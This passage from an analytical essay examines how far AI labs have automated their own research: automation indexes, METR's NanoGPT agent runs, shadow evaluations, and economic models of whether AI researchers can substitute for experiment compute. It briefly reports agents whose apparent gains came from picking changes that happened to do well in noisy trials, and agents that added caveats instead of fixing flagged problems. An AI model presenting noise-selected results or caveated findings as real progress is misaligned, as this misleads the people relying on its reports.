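Changes in the success rate over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that people may hand over different tasks as models improve. The rate will understate the improvement if people start giving agents harder work, and overstate it if they learn to hand over only the tasks agents are good at.

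Some of the shift is visible without a classifier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents may have caused part of that increase, but OpenAI's compute had also grown.

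People still make most of the decisions. High-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. According to iXBT, post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of OpenAI's most capable models. Some staff in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had worked out solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another pretraining researcher thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but was not at all confident that this would last.

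### Anthropic's index and the pace of its research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of all its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how automated the research was, so the ratings might be too generous to Claude, and outsiders can't check them.

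Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is compatible with the rapid rise in the index. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of working time, and Claude does all of that work without needing any human attention. People still have to do the other 74 percent, so the lab can go at most 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. It would have to hand over half of the work to double its pace this way.

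Economists and engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it in programming when Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR cites a report by Anthropic that one of its models increased the lines of code the company merged eightfold, but cautions that code production is hard to relate to research productivity.

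A survey at OpenAI gives another way to estimate the effect on pace. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount.

If losing the agents would be as bad as losing 30 percent of compute, the speed-up from the agents depends on the elasticity of progress with respect to compute. With the elasticity of 0.43 from the survey for *AI 2027*, a lab with 70 percent of its compute makes 0.7^0.43 = 0.86 times as much progress, so the agents raise progress by about 17 percent. The answer about headcount gives about 18 percent if the elasticity for human researchers is 0.325, as in the imaginary lab.

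The two estimates agree partly by luck, because one elasticity comes from opinions and the other from an invented budget. Staff may also have imagined falling back on older agents. If so, their answers understate the value of having agents at all. Still, both estimates are far below the fourfold gain in personal productivity that Anthropic's staff reported, and both are consistent with a lab whose pace has not doubled.

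OpenAI's model gains don't settle whether automated research is speeding up its progress. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI measures 14 points a year across the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, but the two indexes use different tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models score better on its own version. Even a real difference could come from extra training compute.

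### What agents discover by themselves

Tests with a known answer show little about AI's ability to do research. In one, an AI system gets the data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. Anthropic points out that public tests like this can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. A better test requires the AI to produce something new and compares the result with what people achieve.

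Epoch AI's InnovationEval makes that comparison against a method people had already found. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of that method's gain. If the method had cut a training run from 100 hours to 50, 15 percent of the gain would cut it to 92.5 hours, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one.

METR's NanoGPT experiment compares agents and people using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. To find the horizon, METR plotted progress against spending for agents and for people, and looked for the point where the two lines crossed.

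For people, METR used its estimate that each 1 percent gain costs $2,500. That estimate rests mainly on interviews with only two prolific contributors, who said the work took around 16 hours. For the agents, METR made six long runs starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The agents had continuous use of four machines with H100 chips to test their ideas.

After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. For $3,000, people would cut the training time by about 1.2 percent, or one second. So even at the $3,000 horizon, agents were cheaper than people only for roughly the first second saved.

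GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the models had selected changes that happened to do well in noisy trials. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements, although METR thinks the project's maintainer would accept only about 70 percent of the best models' changes.

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so the first run has already found most of what the second could. People make slower progress at first but keep improving for longer.

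If agents' returns no longer diminished faster than people's, the two lines would never cross and there would be no horizon to measure. METR suggests that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would count as automation under many current definitions.

The experiment may overstate how well agents do on new problems, because NanoGPT is a public problem and a developer may have trained its model on it. It may also understate how much agents can help with research, because METR tested them working without people, and a person with an agent may do much better than either alone. METR also thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so a better set-up would reduce the cost, though METR doubts it would raise the largest speed-up the agents reached.

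Much research has no score as clear as training time. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues describe testing agents on such work with what they call shadow evaluations. They found two AI papers that had not yet come out and asked the authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars of API credits and compute, to answer those questions and write their own papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

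The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviews found many of the problems the experts later raised, they added caveats to the findings instead of doing the work differently. Both runs ended with more than half the API budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped these agents.

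Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The AI as Normal Technology team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and it acknowledges that this could have influenced the study. It recruited collaborators who don't all share that view. One reader added that the test covers both the model and the software around it. Planning time and deciding when to change course may depend heavily on that software, so better software could improve the results without a better model.

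Agents do best in these tests when they can check an idea quickly and cheaply. This matters for algorithmic progress because efficiency is easier to score than most research. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues expect rapid gains in efficiency, though they don't think these will lead to broad self-improvement. But some efficiency research is expensive to check. METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether a new pretraining method works on its largest models. The agents' progress on a program that trains a model in under two minutes may not carry over to such work.

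### What labs would have to publish

For now, outsiders have to rely on what each lab chooses to release to estimate how much of its research is automated. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds that no one systematically reports how much of the research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Several labs say that AI writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

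OpenAI wants the law to require labs to track and publish their progress toward AI that improves itself. Its own reports already do much of this, but they leave out the share of research compute used to run AI systems that do research. If OpenAI published that share for a single date, readers could convert the 100-fold growth figure into an actual level.

A few percentages are sometimes enough to calculate such a share. After OpenAI restricted work with Astra on 7 August, the compute it gave to Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59.2 percent in a week. The compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. OpenAI never stated that share, and it has not released enough numbers to calculate the share for research inference.

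Labs could also agree on a common measure of results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its own values as a first step, although they help competitors see where it stands. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and depends on choices that differ between labs, such as how they divide text into tokens. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable.

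Any report of perplexity would also have to include each model's training compute, since a bigger training run lowers perplexity even without better methods.

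## Find out which use of compute limits the research

Even if OpenAI published the share of its research compute that it uses to run AI researchers, readers couldn't tell what the lab would gain by raising that share. An AI researcher usually has to test an idea for a better training method, and the test needs chips too. If the chips for experiments are already busy, ten more AI researchers may only make the queue longer. In METR's NanoGPT runs, the agents' experiments cost far more than the agents did.

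### How well AI researchers can stand in for experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and the buyer minimizes costs. If σ is 2 and compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to researchers, the lab uses about two percent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

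Take a lab where AI does all the research. Let E be its experiment compute and N its number of AI researchers, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

R = (½E^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Equal weights are close to the imaginary lab's budget, where experiments take 52.5 percent of research spending.

Now the lab runs ten times as many AI researchers with the same experiment compute. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and R = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.8. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of E × N, which gives 3.2. As σ approaches 0, R approaches the smaller of E and N.

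| σ | Research effort with 10× the AI researchers | With 100× | With unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

A lab's budget share shows roughly what a few more AI researchers are worth now, while σ determines how that value changes as the lab adds more. In this example, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI researchers starts at 0.5. After the tenfold increase, it falls to 0.09 if σ is 0.5 and rises to 0.76 if σ is 2.

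Better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so σ also affects whether progress can keep speeding itself up. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale derive when this can happen in a lab with a fixed stock of chips, once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, it is enough for r, the return to research, to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on AI researchers must exceed 1, so r must exceed 2 if the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

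These conditions assume a fixed supply of experiments. If better methods also let the lab run the same tests on fewer chips, it can run more experiments as it adds AI researchers, and a low σ matters less.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. If that relative price halves and σ = 2, a lab uses four times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill doubles relative to its wage bill. If σ = 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, so its compute bill falls relative to its wage bill.

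The four firms greatly increased their compute per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. With equal weights and that σ, having ten times as many AI researchers would multiply research effort by about 4.6.

In the other version of their model, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute for training the lab's main models. If a lab's models grow tenfold, its experiments may have to grow tenfold too, and the same chips will then run a tenth as many. Each unit of compute got cheaper between 2014 and 2024, but frontier models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

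In this version, labs spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments even as experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, which suggests that researchers are a poor substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

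Each version has a serious problem. If the first were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second requires data on how many near-frontier experiments labs ran, which Whitfill and Wu did not have. They assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every firm in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, so the estimate can't reflect any cuts labs made as each experiment became more expensive.

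The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each firm used.

They tried several other samples and methods. The first version usually gave a σ between 1.5 and 2.8, but it gave 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call that result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, which under their own conditions makes a lasting acceleration implausible. The second version never gave a σ above 0.13.

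Neither estimate deserves much weight as a forecast. Both come from a period when nearly all researchers were human, and the model treats all labour alike. An AI researcher that thinks faster or chooses better experiments might replace compute in a way that another average employee can't.

### How labs divide their research compute

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that three companies spent only a small part of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending in order to sell shares to the public.

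| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released, so this share is an upper limit on experiment compute. These are also shares of spending. Chips used for experiments spend more time idle, between runs or after failed jobs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

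The final-training shares are uncertain. MiniMax's would be about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimated within a very wide range. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. In those accounts, OpenAI spread its research compute costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two.

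On these estimates, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training. Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third comes from OpenAI's own accounting categories, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how it separates "research" from "training". If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong one doesn't affect their estimates of σ, because those estimates depend only on changes. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

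OpenAI also has to split its chips between R&D and serving customers. R&D took nearly three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024, but about half of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All of these figures predate the steep rise in OpenAI's internal use of agents during 2026, so they can't show how a lab now divides its research compute between experiments and AI researchers.

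### Getting more from each experiment

Even if the number of experiments is fixed, AI researchers might learn more from each one. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give it 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, the company's compute for experiments and training keeps growing as before, and it gets extra compute to run the copies.

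| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time with the AI copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10× |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

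We can roughly translate these answers into σ. If we treat the speed-up as a rise in research effort and use equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a 2-fold speed-up at σ = 0.5 and a 20-fold speed-up at about σ = 0.93. But σ = 1 would fit the answers just as well if labour's weight were between 10 and 44 percent, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the inputs are complements. These researchers do seem to have expected large gains from extra labour, though nothing close to 900-fold.

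The researchers disagreed most about how much waste could be removed. One thought that experiments without bugs would make the experimental part of a project 5 percent faster, while two others guessed 2 to 5 times faster. They disagreed partly about what counts as a bug. A researcher may write perfect code for an experiment and then realise from the results that the question was misguided. Avoiding mistakes like that would save much more compute than avoiding typing errors.

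They also disagreed about choosing experiments. One said competent researchers already choose nearly as well as the noise in their results allows. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so AI researchers could gain a lot by picking more of those. Small experiments should benefit most from cheap labour, because writing the code is often the slowest part. Debugging helps large runs less, since labs find most bugs in smaller versions first.

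The interviewers knew the five participants professionally and asked them about AI systems far better than any the participants had used. Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt compares three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

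| Company | Time for research | Researchers and engineers | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Typical for a frontier lab |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | A frontier lab after rapid hiring |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Equal to the world's 100 best |

The 50 years represent AI researchers working 50 times as fast as people for one year. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He expects the gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to be at least as large, and his best guess is about 20-fold.

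One objection is that labs may already have roughly the right mix of labour and compute. A farm would grow much less wheat if it lost most of its water, but if it already has enough, a hundred times more would add little. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. AI research used more than ten million times as much compute in 2025 as in 2012, and in neither year was it obvious that more labour or more compute had stopped helping.

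A commenter also objects that labs have built their methods around their present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would struggle partly because it had to use those methods in a week, whereas a company that had always worked under such limits would have developed different ones. SlowCorp's failure would then make research look more dependent on labour than it is. Greenblatt's estimate also comes from intuition about hypothetical companies, so it can't replace a measurement of σ.

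### When a small test misleads

If research depends on near-frontier experiments, the growth in labs' compute may have helped them little. Labs had ten million times as much compute in 2025, but their largest models had grown too, so the number of experiments they could run near that scale may hardly have changed. A commenter on *Slow corporations* makes this point. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ also falls to zero when they assume that near-frontier experiments are what matter.

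Some methods seem to need large models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 but work for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A million AI researchers experimenting on GPT-2 might therefore have rejected it. Another commenter on *Slow corporations* guesses that developers usually prove new training methods with at least 1% of the final run's compute, but has never worked at a frontier lab.

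Greenblatt replies that a lab could choose to train a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size, if AI researchers can improve methods much faster at that scale. He imagines a final run with about a thousandth of the compute the lab could otherwise use, and estimates that using less compute would set the lab back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. AI researchers who speed up progress twentyfold would make up for that in a few months, but at twice the normal speed they would need more than two years.

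He also notes that if findings from smaller models never carried over, as a strong version of the objection claims, little of what researchers learned before 2020 would help today's labs, but they still use transformers. The number of useful experiments a lab can run depends on how much smaller than the final run they can be and still give useful results. AI researchers can run plenty if a test at a thousandth of the scale usually gives the right answer, but very few if it has to be a tenth.

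### What an hour of inference costs

When a lab runs short of chips, its AI researchers compete for them with customers as well as with experiments. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that all its work shares a single pool of compute and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

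In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. At most 27 percent went to serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use.

Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. If an hour on an H100 costs the company $2, a typical rental price, selling that hour to customers brings in about $13.70. Partner fees and marketing take about 19 percent of revenue, which leaves roughly $11. An AI researcher that uses the same hour therefore costs the company about $11 in lost sales, more than five times the rent.

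This is an average, and Anthropic would probably have to cut its prices to sell several times as much. The cost is also lower at times of day when customers leave chips idle. But it may have been rising overall, since demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The filing also reports revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter. That figure is a poor guide to lost sales because it divides revenue by all of the company's compute, including compute used for research, which brings in no revenue.

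An hour of experiments costs the same $11 in lost sales, so that cost gives a lab no reason to prefer AI researchers to experiments or the reverse, though it raises the return that both must earn. Anthropic evidently expects its research to pay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. More chips would ease the choice between AI researchers and experiments, but Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so for now it mostly has to divide what it has.

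Governments could change that choice. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026) proposes that officials identify the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once research passed a threshold, incentives would move compute and talent from it to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. The paper leaves the thresholds to later analysis.

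The effect of such a policy would depend on which compute it moved. For the lab with ten times its original number of AI researchers, unchanged experiment compute and σ at 0.5, halving the number of AI researchers lowers research effort by 8 percent, while halving experiment compute lowers it by 48 percent. A rule that covered only inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, would therefore hardly slow this lab.

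### What more inference can buy

If experiments limit research, a lab's progress still depends on its own compute, because a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, however many good ideas its AI researchers have. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of that year. Cheaper AI researchers alone would not let MiniMax make up that difference.

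More inference alone would not give Anthropic much of a lead over an equally large rival either. Suppose two labs each use 10 units of compute for experiments and 10 to run AI researchers, and each then gets 90 more. One lab gives all 90 to its AI researchers. The other splits them equally between the two uses, so it has 55 for each.

| σ | All 90 units to AI researchers | Divided equally |
|---|---|---|
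| 2 | 4.3× | 5.5× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 5.5× |

At σ = 0.5, the second lab gets three times as much research effort from the same chips. The first lab would have done nearly as well by adding only a few units of compute to each use and selling the rest to customers.

Counting all of a lab's chips as if they all ran AI researchers makes the lab look much stronger than it is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Greenblatt's scenario assumes that a future AI researcher working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100, so the whole stock could run about 8.7 million of them. But those chips also have to serve customers, run experiments and train new models. If 12 percent of the chips ran AI researchers, as in the imaginary lab, there would be about a million researchers. If σ is well below 1, even that could be far more than the lab has experiments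 for.

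## Separate a lab's own progress from what the whole industry shares

A lab with enough chips for its AI researchers and their experiments still gets some of its methods from elsewhere. To test whether automation increases the share of algorithmic progress that a lab produces itself, an observer has to know what that share was before automation. A rise to 90 percent would be a large change from 30 percent but a small one from 85.

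Labs don't normally report this number, so observers have to estimate it. They can find out who invented each of a lab's methods, or compare many labs' models statistically.

### Trace each method to its inventor

An observer can list the methods a lab has adopted, who invented each one, and how much it raised the lab's efficiency. For example, the optimizer Muon (an optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model during training) came out of the public NanoGPT contest. According to METR, the labs that made GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, have since used Muon to train them. The efficiency these labs gained from Muon counts as shared progress, except for any gains from improvements they made to it themselves.

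The gains on such a list usually overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small language models, one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. A lab will therefore probably measure a smaller gain from its own method if it adds that method after all the public ones than if it adds it first. It can average the gain over different orders, but each order takes more training runs.

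Only people inside a lab can make a complete list of its methods. Outsiders see the methods the lab has described, which are more likely to be public already, so outsiders will tend to underestimate how much of the lab's progress is its own.

### Compare many labs' models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Its regression divides each model's score into parts for training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

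Mertens and colleagues measure scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times as much training compute adds 0.79 to a model's score. Models from the last of the three periods, which began in July 2024, score 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute and developer. Reaching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would therefore have taken about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5). They call this shared algorithmic progress.

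At the frontier, they find that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. The change in score between them breaks down like this:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Release period | +0.7 |
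| Developer | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. The 0.3 is the difference between OpenAI's efficiency and Meta's, so dividing it by the 1.0 for release period and developer together doesn't show that 30 percent of progress was a lab's own. The regression gives each developer one fixed level for the whole period, so it can't measure how fast any lab improved its own methods. If a lab's advantage grew, the regression counts that growth in the remainder.

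A more serious problem is that the release-period effect doesn't separate progress labs shared from progress they made independently at a similar pace. Suppose ten equal labs each triple their algorithmic efficiency every year. If they publish everything and each lab gets nine tenths of its progress from the other nine, the own share is 10 percent. The own share rises to 100 percent if they publish nothing and each finds all of its improvements alone. A regression on dates and developers would give the same result in both cases, a common threefold gain each year. The 7.5-fold gain is therefore progress that labs had in common, but some of it may have come from labs working separately.

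The size of the common gain also depends on which models go into the regression. Mertens and colleagues ran it separately on the larger and smaller models from major developers, with 61 models in each group. Converting those coefficients the same way gives a common gain of about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. The 51-fold figure is high partly because scores rose more slowly with compute among the larger models, so a given rise in score converts into more compute. The 1.7-fold figure is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. With the larger models' coefficient for compute, the 5,000-fold increase accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. Compute is still the biggest single contributor, but by a much smaller margin.

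### Labs choose how much compute to use

Labs decide how much to spend on training after seeing how well their algorithms work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort an estimate of common progress. A lab with excellent algorithms may release the best model without a very large training run, while a lab with weaker ones scales up to compensate. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 may be examples of such scaling, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes them as probably inefficient for their size.

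If this happens often, models trained with a lot of compute look weak for their size. The regression then underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the labs with the best algorithms also do the largest training runs, both errors are reversed.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 93 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of training data was −0.5, and 16.5 percent when it was +0.5. These figures depend heavily on Whitfill's assumption about how much labs' algorithms differ.

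To gauge the actual error, Whitfill compares two estimates of how strongly a model's performance depends on the amount of training data. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give an exponent of about 0.37. An influential 2024 study of past models, which assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate everywhere, gives 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the study may have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study's explanation for the gap is the size of the models in its data.

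An error that large would ruin an estimate of a lab's own share of progress. If the lab measured its own contribution correctly but divided it by a total nine times too large, a true share of 90 percent would come out as 10 percent.

Mertens and colleagues partly address this problem by including developers in their regression, which accounts for labs that are consistently better or worse. This doesn't help when a lab finds a better method and changes the size of its next training run as a result. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data on events that changed a lab's compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might be one such event.

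### What a developer's advantage can consist of

Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ by up to 61 times in how efficiently they turn training compute into test scores. The baseline is a group of small developers, many of them far from the frontier. Microsoft's figure is 60.5 and Nvidia's is about the same, while DeepSeek's is only 2.3.

OpenAI's estimate is about 10, but the published standard error gives a 95 percent range from roughly 0.2 to more than 500. Anthropic's and xAI's estimates are about as uncertain. The evidence of an advantage is therefore clear for Microsoft and Nvidia, but not for these three labs, whose secret methods would matter most to the claim. OpenAI's central estimate is also only about 1.2 times Anthropic's, so a lab could have a large advantage over small developers and almost none over a close rival.

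The estimates are loose partly because these labs disclose so little. Most of the 809 models come from a leaderboard of models that anyone can download. The training compute for 16 of the others, including important frontier models, comes from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Leaving those 16 out doesn't change the main pattern.

Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" for any lasting difference between developers, including better data, good engineering and help from a larger "teacher" model. Labs can buy some of these advantages. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that the training-data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from big AI labs. A lab that spends more on expert-written examples will look more efficient in the regression, although a rival with enough money could hire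 the same experts.

Teacher models can produce very large apparent gains. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training compute makes this look like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, text written by other models, so some of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may have come from the compute used to build the models that wrote that text.

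Models from a single developer also differ widely in efficiency. After accounting for developer, date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A company that used one powerful secret in all its models would show less variation, though companies also build some models for purposes that have little to do with MMLU-Pro.

The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results therefore describe labs before agents did much of their research. They are a useful baseline, but they can't show whether automation has changed anything since.

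### Public methods that need a lot of compute

A lab with more compute can also gain more than its rivals from an idea that everyone knows. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that took larger training runs.

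They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the training compute that the trend among notable models gives for 2023, and estimated how much efficiency had improved since LSTMs:

| Change | Gain at that compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| More training data relative to model size | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at any size | 2.6× |

Together these come to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains grow with compute, account for 88 percent of the doublings in that total. Both are public, since Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the finding about training data in 2022.

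The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Epoch AI objects that the estimate extrapolates the results over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Another version of the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on the ICML conference website, gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the other version's figure. Both versions attribute close to 90 percent of the total to changes that depend on scale, so that share seems more stable than the total.

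The effect is large enough to matter even within the range the experiments covered. Epoch AI puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so ten times the compute raised the advantage about 2.6 times. Suppose two labs still use LSTMs, one with ten times as much training compute as the other, and both switch to transformers after reading the same paper. If the pattern from the experiments holds, the larger lab's effective compute (the amount an LSTM would need for the same result) grows from 10 times the smaller lab's to 10 × 2.6 = 26 times.

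All of this comes from one public paper, so it isn't internal progress, but a lab with less training compute gets less of it. A correlation between labs' compute and their algorithmic efficiency is therefore weak evidence for the claim about automated research. Labs with more compute might have better secret methods, or they might use published ones in larger training runs. The second advantage comes from training compute and doesn't depend on how many AI researchers a lab runs.

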